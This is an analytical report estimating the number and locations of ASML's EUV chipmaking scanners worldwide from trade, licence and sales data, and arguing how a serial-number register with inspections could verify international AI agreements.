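The best starting point is a map in the 2023 slides of Maas and colleagues. Its 19 entries cover fabs that were already open and fabs that chipmakers had only announced. The entries for TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea each represent several sites.

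Several of the newer sites are now operating. TSMC began 4 nm production in Arizona in late 2024 and 2 nm production in Kaohsiung a year later. Intel has scanners at Fab 52 in Arizona, and Rapidus has at least one in Hokkaido.

Intel runs no EUV scanners in Ohio, Germany or Israel, the sites of its other expansion plans. In July 2025 it cancelled its planned fab in Magdeburg, Germany, and slowed construction in Ohio, where it had already postponed the start of production to 2030 or 2031. The Israeli press reported in June 2024 that Intel had stopped work on its expansion in Kiryat Gat.

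Samsung postponed the planned start of production in Taylor, Texas, from 2024 to 2026, so that fab may have scanners by now. Micron broke ground in Clay, New York, only in January 2026. It expected the first wafers from its new fab in Boise, Idaho, in mid-2027, so scanners could be arriving there about now.

The map leaves out Hiroshima, where Micron has since introduced EUV. It also has only one entry for SK Hynix in South Korea, so it doesn't distinguish the company's M16 fab from the newer M15X.

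In the table, "machines reported" means scanners that somebody has seen or announced at that site. The last column rates confidence in the site's state, not in the number of machines.

| Country | Site | State in late 2026 | Machines reported | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC, several sites including Kaohsiung | Running | – | 2023 map, TSMC's production announcements | High |
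| Taiwan | Micron, Taichung | Running | – | Trade press | High |
| South Korea | Samsung, Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek | Running | 1 High-NA, probably in Hwaseong | 2023 map, trade press | High |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, M16 in Icheon | Running | 1 High-NA | TrendForce | High |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, M15X in Cheongju | Probably running | – | SK Hynix's prospectus | Medium |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Yongin; Samsung, P5 | Not yet equipped | 0 | Plans for 2027 | Medium |
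| United States | Intel, D1X in Oregon | Running | 5 Low-NA, 3 High-NA | A visit in 2024, Intel | High |
| United States | Intel, Fab 52 in Arizona | Running | 4 Low-NA | An observer in 2025 | High |
| United States | TSMC, Arizona | Running | – | 4 nm production | High |
| United States | Micron, development fab in Boise | Probably running | – | 2023 map | Medium |
| United States | Albany NanoTech, New York | High-NA in assembly, older machine presumed | 1 High-NA, in assembly | Hess, 2023 map | High |
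| United States | Samsung, Taylor | Unclear | – | Production planned for 2026 | Low |
| United States | Micron, new fab in Boise | Perhaps being equipped | – | First wafers planned for 2027 | Low |
| United States | Intel, Ohio; Micron, Clay | Not yet equipped | 0 | Company schedules | Medium |
| Ireland | Intel, Fab 34 | Running | – | Intel's first-light announcement | High |
| Japan | Rapidus, Chitose | Running | 1 Low-NA | Rapidus | High |
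| Japan | Micron, Hiroshima | Running | – | Trade press | Medium |
| Belgium | imec, Leuven | Probably running | – | 2023 map | Medium |
| Netherlands | ASML and imec, Veldhoven | Running | 1 High-NA | van Gerven | High |
| Germany | Intel, Magdeburg | Cancelled | 0 | Intel, July 2025 | High |
| Israel | Intel, Kiryat Gat | Halted | 0 | Israeli press, June 2024 | Medium |

The running machines listed in the column for customers' sites total 15, or 4% of the world's fleet. The column has no number for TSMC's sites in Taiwan, which have more scanners than all the others combined.

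Leuven may soon have a High-NA scanner as well. In June 2023, ASML (2023) announced plans with imec for a High-NA pilot line there, and one of the unidentified High-NA machines that ASML was shipping or installing in September 2026 could be for that line.

### Announcements, permits and service offices

Chipmakers often announce the first EUV scanner at a new fab, as Rapidus did in Chitose and Intel did in Ireland. They rarely announce later ones, so announcements are good evidence of where scanners are and when they arrived, but poor evidence of how many there are.

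Building permits and local newspapers are most useful for ruling sites out. They show when construction began and whether the cleanroom is finished, and a fab can't have a working scanner until it is. They can also reveal a large hydrogen supply, which suggests EUV because the scanners use the gas to keep tin off their mirrors. But other chipmaking machines use hydrogen too, and building permits don't list the lithography tools to be installed.

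ASML's offices and job advertisements also help show where the scanners are, because its engineers have to be near the machines they look after. But ASML's EUV support staff in Chandler, Arizona, could serve either Intel or TSMC, which both have EUV fabs in the Phoenix area. According to a post on SemiWiki, Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said that the company's American staff work in two factories, three research centres and 14 customer sites. At most seven American sites in the table could have an EUV scanner by now, which suggests that ASML's staff at the other customer sites look after DUV machines.

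### Trade figures from the Netherlands to Taiwan

Every scanner for Taiwan has to leave the Netherlands as an export, so it should appear in trade statistics. Customs offices file machines for making chips under code 8486.20 of the Harmonized System, the international classification of goods. Parts have a separate code, 8486.90. An upper limit for the number of scanners on a route is

scanners ≤ value of exports under 8486.20 ÷ price of one scanner

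It's only an upper limit because the code also covers DUV scanners and machines for deposition, etching and other steps.

Year-to-year changes have the same problem. Statistics Netherlands' *Exports to Taiwan up, exports to US and China down* reports that Dutch goods exports to Taiwan rose by more than €2.6 billion in 2025, mainly because of chipmaking machinery. That increase would pay for 11 more scanners at ASML's average Low-NA price of €233 million in early 2025, but ASML's worldwide EUV sales rose by only four that year, from 44 to 48. Taiwan could have received 11 more only if other countries received seven fewer.

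Higher prices probably explain part of the difference. ASML recognised €2.9 billion for 17 EUV systems in the first quarter of 2023 (StatementDog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2023 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, 2023) and €2 billion for 12 in the second (StatementDog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2023 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2023), or about €170 million per system. If the price had reached €200 million by 2024, 20 scanners would have cost Taiwanese fabs €660 million more in 2025 than in 2024. Subtracting that amount from the difference leaves €1.9 billion, or about eight scanners, and any extra DUV machines would reduce the number further.

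Upgrades cause a different error. The parts for a faster light source can cost millions and belong under 8486.90, so adding the two codes would count upgrades as scanners.

Timing matters most in monthly or quarterly figures. A scanner travels in dozens of containers, and if some leave in December and the rest in January, the figures for each month and each year include only part of the machine. Customs data also record shipments rather than recognised sales. In the first quarter of 2023 ASML shipped nine EUV systems and recognised sales of 17, so even a perfect count from customs records would have been just over half of reported sales. In the next quarter it shipped 13 and recognised sales of 12.

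Trade figures are therefore better for checking claims than for counting scanners. If Dutch exports under 8486.20 were worth €2 billion in a year, a report that 20 scanners reached Taiwan that year would have to be wrong.

### What Dutch export licences record

ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) confirms that EUV sales need an export licence. Licence records separate EUV from DUV much better than trade codes do. EUV scanners are on the EU's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The list covers scanners that use a wavelength below 193 nm or can print features of 45 nm or less according to a set formula. Immersion DUV scanners fall just outside both limits because they use light of exactly 193 nm and the formula gives them 50 nm. The Netherlands controls them through its own national list.

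In January 2025 Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Edge Malaysia, that the Dutch foreign ministry must disclose licences for goods on the EU list, such as EUV tools, but not for DUV tools on the national list. The ministry explained that outsiders could easily trace DUV licence figures to a particular company. Later that year, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) described its published lists as complete, including for China. The two statements agree on EUV but are hard to reconcile on DUV.

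The Dutch government's *Reporting practices with regard to military and dual-use goods* lists a monthly report on dual-use exports among its publications. According to the minister's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government has issued about 5,500 dual-use licences since January 2020 and published the information on them. But a licence rarely corresponds to one scanner. The Dutch government's export-control report for 2024 gives these totals:

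| Type of dual-use licence | Issued in 2024 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, outside the EU | 611 | €352 million |
| Global | 186 | €32,776 million |
| Within the EU | 53 | €1,144 million |
| Unlisted goods (catch-all) | 5 | €7 million |

A global licence covers many shipments to many countries outside the EU, and the exporter checks each shipment for unwanted uses under a government-approved compliance programme. The 611 individual licences were together worth less than two scanners, so ASML must be exporting nearly all its scanners under global licences. The government can't break down the value of global licences by destination, and its map of licensed exports covers only 1% of the total. For the same reason, the Council of the EU's ranking of destinations underrates places such as Taiwan that receive much of their equipment under global licences.

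The Dutch government evidently has more detailed information than it publishes. The rules for one Dutch general licence require users to report, on request, the goods, quantity, value, final destination, and name and address of the recipient or end user (Staatscourant, 2024). If global licences require similar reports, which seems likely, officials could list every EUV scanner that has left the EU and its first recipient.

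The Dutch authorities would know less about a scanner's later moves. Dual-use goods that only pass through the Netherlands normally need no licence or notification, and the minister told parliament that the government doesn't know which goods these are or where they go. A scanner moved from one foreign fab to another through a Dutch port could therefore be missing from the records.

### Testing the export figures

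The same report for 2024 also gives the value of actual dual-use exports by destination, including those under global licences. The last column shows how many scanners the money would buy at €200 million each.

| Destination | Dual-use exports, 2024 | Equivalent in scanners |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | €4,510 million | 22.6 |
| United States | €4,338 million | 21.7 |
| Taiwan | €2,304 million | 11.5 |
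| United Kingdom | €1,089 million | 5.4 |
| Switzerland | €345 million | 1.7 |
| China | €250 million | 1.3 |
| Japan | €151 million | 0.8 |

Britain and Switzerland have no EUV fabs, so their €1.4 billion must have paid for other things. China's €250 million covers every kind of dual-use good on the EU list, and the figure was almost the same in 2023, at €253 million. Because it is close to the price of one scanner, someone expecting to find a smuggled machine could easily misread it.

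The Dutch figures can be checked against a known delivery to Japan. Rapidus's first scanner arrived there in December 2024, and Japan entered the Dutch top ten that year with €151 million for all dual-use goods, less than one scanner should have cost. Some of the scanner's containers may have been counted in 2025, or ASML may have declared a value below the final price. Whatever the reason, the figures can omit part of a delivered scanner's value.

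The figures for South Korea, the United States and Taiwan add up to 56 scanners, but ASML sold only 44 worldwide in 2024. Most of the excess is probably in the American figure. Intel, TSMC and Micron are unlikely to have installed more than six scanners in the United States that year. ASML also has two factories there, so some of the exports may have been modules sent to those factories. Replacing the American figure of 22 with six and adding one for Japan gives a total of 41, which is close to actual sales.

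If so, the Korean and Taiwanese figures may be roughly right. At prices from €170 million to €233 million per scanner, Taiwan would have received 10 to 14 scanners in 2024. The owner estimates assume that TSMC bought about 22 that year, nearly all of them for Taiwan. South Korea would have received 19 to 27, compared with about 16 a year in the estimates for Samsung and SK Hynix. This suggests that Taiwan has fewer scanners than the owner estimates imply and that South Korea has more. The evidence is weak because it covers only one year and the Japanese figure shows that the values can be too low.

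### What ASML's sales by region add

ASML publishes its system sales by region every quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, South Korea accounted for 45%, Taiwan for 23%, China for 19% and the United States for 12%. *ASML Q3 2025 slides* (2025) describes the regional shares as based on where ASML ships the machines. A scanner for TSMC's Arizona fab should therefore count as an American sale, so the figures are more useful for locating machines than for identifying their owners.

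Applying the shares to the roughly 16 EUV scanners sold that quarter would put three of them in China. Leaving China out, as in the estimate for TSMC, gives South Korea about nine, Taiwan four and the United States two. Each number could easily be wrong by two or three because the shares include DUV machines.

China's purchases can also make the other shares misleading. In the third quarter of 2025, China's share jumped from 27% to 42% (the latter also reported by the Taipei Times, 2025), while Taiwan's fell from 35% to 30%. Excluding China, Taiwan's share rose from 48% to 52%. In July 2026, ASML still expected China to provide about 20% of its €44 billion to €45 billion in total sales for the year. That is about €9 billion, the price of nearly 40 EUV scanners.

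The shares still set an upper limit. ASML's total sales in the third quarter of 2025 were €7.5 billion, so Taiwan's 30% share of system sales was at most €2.25 billion, enough for no more than nine Low-NA scanners.

*ASML "2028년까지 반도체 장비 공급 부족"…韓 최대 시장* (박, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that South Korea was again the largest market for new machines in the third quarter of 2026, ahead of Taiwan and China.

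### Country totals

The country totals come mainly from the owner estimates, because the trade and licence figures are too rough to replace them. Samsung and SK Hynix account for 105 scanners, all listed in the table under South Korea. Any scanners Samsung has installed in Texas should be counted in the American total instead.

The table places 175 of TSMC's 180 scanners in Taiwan and five in Arizona. The Arizona estimate is based on the capacity TSMC announced in 2020 for its first fab there, 20,000 wafers a month. At 14 EUV layers per wafer, the fab has to make 280,000 exposures a month, which takes four to six scanners if each exposes 1,760 to 2,640 wafers a day. The table also assumes that Micron has three of its eight scanners in Taichung, three in Hiroshima and two in Boise.

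| Country | Running, December 2026 | Range | Share of world fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 178 | 150–200 | 51% |
| South Korea | 105 | 80–130 | 30% |
| United States | 34 | 25–50 | 10% |
| Ireland | 12 | 6–18 | 3% |
| Japan | 6 | 2–12 | 2% |
| Belgium | 1 | 0–3 | Under 1% |
| Not placed | 15 | – | 4% |
| **World** | **351** | **325–365** | **100%** |

The table leaves out ASML's own machines in the Netherlands. It has no row for China, because ASML's list places no scanner there.

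Taiwan's range extends further below the estimate than above it because the Dutch export figure for 2024 is low. The American range extends further above the estimate than below it because Samsung's fab in Taylor and TSMC's second fab in Arizona could both have received unreported scanners. The 15 unplaced scanners could be anywhere, but judging by the Dutch exports, they are more likely to be in South Korea than in Taiwan.

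## How exact an outside census can be and what a treaty register would need

An outsider can estimate the number of running EUV scanners to within about 5%. That is accurate enough to estimate the world's chipmaking capacity but not to police a treaty, because a single missing machine would go unnoticed. A treaty would need a register listing every scanner by serial number, and inspectors to check it. Researchers have published several plans for verifying limits on AI chips, but only one of those discussed here clearly recommends a register that includes EUV scanners.

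### The error budget

| Quantity | Best estimate | Range | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever shipped, September 2026 | 388 | 375–400 | 3% |
| Running worldwide, December 2026 | 351 | 325–365 | 4–7% |
| In transit or in assembly, December 2026 | 29 | 20–37 | About 30% |
| TSMC | 180 | 160–200 | 11% |
| Samsung | 75 | 55–100 | About 30% |
| Intel | 38 | 29–47 | 24% |
| SK Hynix | 30 | 25–36 | Nearly 20% |
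| Micron | 8 | 4–15 | 50–90% |
| Taiwan | 178 | 150–200 | About 14% |
| South Korea | 105 | 80–130 | 24% |
| Intel's Oregon site, Low-NA only | 14 | 9–19 | 36% |
| Intel's Irish fab | 12 | 6–18 | 50% |

The relative error grows as the fleet is divided by owner and site, because ASML publishes its worldwide sales but not who bought the machines. Intel's sites are among the better documented. An outsider could do little more than guess how many scanners any one of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan has, based on the fab's output.

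The state of a particular machine is harder still to determine. Public reports place only 15 running scanners at named customer sites, and some of those reports date from 2024. An outsider can say that most of the other 96% of the fleet must be running, but not which ones.

Some errors have little or no effect on some of the counts. Uncertainty about the number of early models hardly affects the count of running scanners, and late acceptances affect only the end of the series. If the estimate for TSMC is ten too high, the estimates for the other owners are ten too low combined, and the world total stays the same. Likewise, crediting a Samsung scanner to SK Hynix doesn't change the count for South Korea.

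ASML's own count gives a more exact world total than adding up the estimates for each owner. It limits the error in the total to about 20 machines, whereas the errors in the owner estimates would combine to about 33 if they are independent.

Errors that push every figure the same way don't cancel out. If fabs take six months to install a scanner instead of three, the estimate of running machines is too high for every owner. An omission from ASML's records would be worse, because the sales total and the company's list both depend on them.

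### Measuring capacity and noticing one missing machine

A 5% error on the 314 scanners that ASML listed as running is about 16 machines. With 20 exposures per wafer and 2,640 exposures a day per scanner, the capacity formula converts them into wafer starts:

16 × 2,640 × 30 ÷ 20 ≈ 63,000 wafer starts a month

At 25 exposures per wafer, the 16 scanners could process about 51,000 wafers a month. This estimate and the previous one both exceed the 40,000 a month that Intel planned for Fab 52. Uncertainty about 16 scanners is acceptable when estimating world capacity, since the output of each scanner is uncertain by about 35% anyway, but it would be unacceptable to a treaty inspector because those machines could equip a large secret fab.

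A census can detect one missing machine only if its error is below 1 in 314, or about 0.3%. The outside reconciliation with ASML's list has an error of 14 machines. Matching each machine to a serial number is the only way to reduce that error to less than one machine, because better data on prices or deliveries would not be enough.

Whether one machine matters depends on what it can make. On the same assumptions, a scanner supports about 4,000 wafer starts a month. A 300 mm wafer holds about 60 chips of the largest size a Low-NA scanner can print in one exposure, roughly that of a big AI processor. If half of them work, one scanner could support production of nearly 120,000 working chips a month. A stolen scanner is no threat on its own, because whoever held it would also need the rest of a fab, a supply of memory and a packaging plant.

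Nuclear inspectors have had to set a similar threshold. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) designs its checks to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. Small diversions in Yugoslavia and South Korea were far below that level. A treaty on chipmaking would have to define a significant quantity of scanners, which may well be a single scanner.

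### What researchers have proposed

Baker describes a hypothetical agreement that would create something very close to a machine register. States would report every cutting-edge AI chip, and the machines that make the chips, to an international organisation. They would give each item's location, technical specifications and unique identifier, and keep this information up to date. The agreement is modelled on nuclear safeguards, under which states declare their nuclear material and inspectors check the declarations. Baker uses it to show that methods from nuclear arms control could be adapted to AI chips, and says explicitly that it is not a policy suggestion.

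*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an international body keep a "secure registry of regulated items". The top tier would include Low-NA and High-NA scanners, Zeiss's optics and the lasers from Cymer, ASML's light-source subsidiary. Firms would have to declare what they hold and keep tamper-resistant records of transfers. If inventories didn't match, the body could cut off a firm's supplies or call for sanctions. The paper doesn't specify what an entry would contain, and parts of it read like a list of equipment types. But inspectors could find a mismatch only if the registry listed individual machines.

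Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on its chip output. They don't ask for a register. Using the number of machines assumes that inspectors can count them on site. Without a register, inspectors would not know how many machines to expect, and if one had left the fab before they arrived, they would just calculate a smaller upper bound.

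*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a register of chips but not of the machines that make them. Each state would have 120 days to list its larger clusters of AI chips, with their locations and any available serial numbers, and would update the list at least every 90 days. A central body would have to authorise and track every sale or transfer of equipment that makes AI chips. Even a transfer between two member states would need the consensus of the treaty's executive council. The commentary lists EUV machines as a key input to monitor.

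Tracking transfers would gradually build a record of new and relocated scanners, but it would leave out the roughly 350 already running until someone moved them. The draft therefore seems to assume that a list of existing machines could be made when needed.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals, including those of Al Ramiah, Wasil, Scher and their colleagues. Its categories include fab inspections, export controls on fab equipment and a registry of chip locations, but no register of chipmaking machines. But Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking the equipment alongside the chips would strengthen controls on fabs. They expect this to matter more as developers learn to train dangerous AI systems on fewer chips, because a smaller secret fab would then be enough.

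Other proposals also depend on knowing where the machines are:

- Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want inspectors to check that fabs have the manufacturing capacity they claim. The checks include inventory audits, which require an inventory.
- Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate both fab inspections and controls on equipment such as EUV machines as of medium readiness, meaning that they still need significant work. They rate a verifiable shutdown of a fab as ready now.
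- *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments allow chipmaking equipment to spread only to places likely to comply with later verification.

A public argument in the Netherlands concerns sales rather than verification. *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* (van Gerven, 2026) describes a proposal by Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten that ASML sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely. Van Gerven replied that only international agreements could put meaningful limits on AI. A sales rule would do little about scanners customers already have, but an agreement could cover them if its members knew where they were.

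### Compiling the register

The obvious starting point for a register is ASML's own list of serial numbers, fixed at a cut-off date. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days for declaring chips. At the rate planned for 2027, ASML would ship about 28 Low-NA scanners in that time, so without a common cut-off date, lists drawn up at the start and end of the period could differ by that many.

| Source | What it adds | What it could miss |
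|---|---|---|
| ASML's serial-number list | Every scanner built, its model, upgrades and first buyer | A machine that ASML left out or did not make |
| Chipmakers' declarations | Present owner, user, building and state | A machine that its owner is hiding |
| Dutch licence records | First shipment out of the EU and first recipient | Later moves, and scanners that stayed in the EU |
| Zeiss's deliveries of optics | A ceiling on the number of scanners built | Nothing below the ceiling, which spare optics would raise |
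| Inspections | Whether a listed scanner is where the list places it | An unlisted scanner at another site |

The register's staff would match these sources by serial number. If ASML listed a scanner that no chipmaker declared, they would know which machine to look for. The two early scanners that GlobalFoundries sold would be a useful test. ASML's records should list GlobalFoundries as the first buyer, and either the present owner should declare the machines or somebody should have proof that they were dismantled.

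A treaty register would need to keep track of retired scanners. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a broken AI chip counts as a working one until the central body has certified its destruction, and nobody may resell its parts without permission. Applying these rules to scanners would interfere with ASML's reuse of modules. As a compromise, the register could list the optics and the light source separately, so that inspectors could follow them from an old machine into a new one. Baker suggests that inspectors or unattended cameras watch the scrapping of chipmaking machines, since an owner could falsely report that one had been destroyed.

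About half of the world's scanners are in Taiwan. Most countries don't recognise Taiwan as a state, so it probably couldn't sign the treaty in the normal way. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A register would be of little use without a similar arrangement.

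A scanner register should be easier to keep current than a chip register. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, which are small enough to carry. Scanners take so long to move that the same notice would give inspectors plenty of time to watch one leave and arrive.

Older treaties have relied on similar lists. According to Scher and colleagues, the parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 supplied inventories of their largest warships and promised to notify each other when they replaced one. Battleships are a better comparison for EUV scanners than AI chips are, because battleships were few, expensive and hard to hide.

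### How many machines to inspect

Suppose that a register has 314 entries and that k of them are false, meaning that the scanner isn't where the list places it. Inspectors choose n entries at random and ask to see those machines. The chance that they find at least one false entry is

P = 1 − C(314 − k, n) ÷ C(314, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all n machines come from the 314 − k true entries. For a 95% chance of success, it has to be 0.05 or less. A good approximation for the number of inspections is

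n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/k)) × (314 − (k − 1) ÷ 2)

rounded up to the next whole number.

| False entries (k) | Machines to inspect (n) | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 95% |
| 2 | 244 | 78% |
| 3 | 198 | 63% |
| 5 | 141 | 45% |
| 10 | 81 | 26% |
| 16 | 53 | 17% |

Sampling is an efficient way to detect large-scale cheating. If 16 entries were false, inspectors would need to see only 53 machines. If only one entry were false, a sample of 81 machines would have just a 26% chance of including it. For chips, Baker likewise recommends random samples where a violation would involve many items.

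Inspectors don't need to rely on samples, because the running scanners are at only about 20 sites and a team that has reached a fab can check every machine in it. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Wasil and colleagues, and Baker puts the IAEA's total at about 2,900 a year in 2019 and 2020. One visit a year to every EUV site would be a small programme compared with the IAEA's, even if the largest sites took several days.

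Sampling sites rather than machines would be a mistake. If all the false entries belong to one fab and inspectors visit ten of 20 sites at random, they have a 50% chance of finding them, whether that fab has one false entry or 15.

An owner might try to show inspectors the same scanner twice by moving it between visits. This is a serious problem with chips, and Baker suggests making data centres hold them for a minimum time before shipping them on. Scanners take so long to move that inspectors could prevent double counting by visiting all of an owner's fabs within a few weeks. They would also have to check the serial numbers of the main modules, because a number plate is much easier to fake than a set of mirrors.

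Scanners in crates are hard to count because inspectors can't tell from the outside what a crate contains. They could seal the crates in Veldhoven and check the seals on arrival, much as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Baker also suggests cameras and GPS devices for chipmaking machines in transit.

### A machine that is missing from the list

All these calculations assume that inspectors draw their sample from the list. A scanner that isn't on the list can't be in the sample, however large the sample is, so inspectors could find all 314 listed scanners in the right place and still miss an unlisted one.

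This has happened with nuclear inspections. As Baker recounts, the IAEA originally concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. The agency has investigated sites in four countries that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War.

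At a declared fab, inspectors can also start from the machines rather than the register. They walk through the building, read the serial number of every scanner they find and look it up. Baker's scheme includes these searches, along with checks of the building's layout for secret rooms. If inspectors read 200 serial numbers and one is missing from the register, the register is about 99.5% complete for declared sites and probably lacks one or two machines there. The estimate doesn't cover scanners in undeclared buildings.

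A scanner could be unlisted because ASML left it out, somebody rebuilt it from used modules, or another company made it. Zeiss's records would help reveal an omission by ASML, since every ASML scanner needs Zeiss optics. Tracking modules from dismantled machines would help reveal a rebuilt scanner. Neither would reveal a machine such as the prototype that former ASML engineers have reportedly built in China. To find such a machine, a treaty would need intelligence, monitoring of specialised suppliers and the right to inspect suspicious sites at short notice.

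Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could currently build a secret fab capable of making frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. They are much less confident that a data centre couldn't be hidden. As the number of chips needed for a violation falls, they expect data centres to become undetectable first. So a treaty that monitored scanners perfectly could still miss a stockpile of chips made before the treaty began.

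### Objections to a register

Chipmakers would object that the register would expose trade secrets. A rival who knew the number and models of scanners at each TSMC site could estimate the company's capacity and expansion plans.

But states have accepted more sensitive disclosures. Baker points out that nearly all have revealed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The register need not be public. Scher and colleagues note that under the 1991 START I treaty, the two sides exchanged coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement. Inspectors would need to see a scanner's serial numbers, but not the mask, the resist or the exposure settings.

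ASML's engineers already visit rival chipmakers' fabs and know what equipment each has, but the chipmakers chose ASML as a supplier and can hold it to a contract. An inspectorate would include people from competing countries, whom Samsung or TSMC might reasonably trust less. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial barriers out of their analysis, so their favourable view of production controls doesn't answer this objection.

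A register would also depend heavily on ASML's records. In the dispute over China, ASML was the accused party and also the main source of evidence. Its remote monitoring of the machines is little help to anyone who doubts the company. Chipmakers' declarations and physical inspections would reduce this dependence, but neither ASML nor the buyer would report a sale they had agreed to hide.

Independent monitoring of what leaves the factory would be the better safeguard. Baker suggests it for highly centralised suppliers, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provides a model. Scher and colleagues describe how it allowed inspectors to weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile out of a former missile plant. ASML assembles most of its scanners in Veldhoven, so inspectors there could see most new machines leave. They would also need to count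 modules, because ASML doesn't always assemble a scanner before shipping it. This monitoring wouldn't reveal whether a scanner shipped before the treaty had been left off the register. Zeiss's old delivery records are probably the best check for that.

Another objection is that the number of machines says less and less about the number of chips. The High-NA fleet shows how quickly this can change. IT之家's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026) reports that the EXE:5200B has reached 135 wafers an hour and should later exceed 180, while ASML aims to raise availability from 84% to 93%. Together, these improvements would increase each machine's output by nearly half:

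(180 × 0.93) ÷ (135 × 0.84) ≈ 1.48

Samsung, TSMC and Intel have also agreed on a technology change that could raise chip production on High-NA machines by 40%, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). If a treaty limited only the number of scanners, its members could increase their capacity by tens of per cent without exceeding the limit.

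The naval treaty dealt with a similar problem by limiting the displacement of warships as well as listing them. A chip treaty could record each scanner's rated wafers per hour and limit the total. ASML supplies the upgrades, so it could report each one. The total would still be only an upper limit on production, perhaps twice what the machines achieve in practice. To measure actual production, inspectors would need instruments on the machines, which Baker also considers. Chipmakers would probably resist instruments more than visits.

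The register would also miss chips made without EUV, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's domestic supply chain already makes some notable AI chips. Adding DUV scanners would close part of this gap but make the register much larger. ASML recognised sales of 279 DUV scanners in 2025, so a register that covered every type would gain almost as many entries in a year as there are EUV scanners running worldwide.
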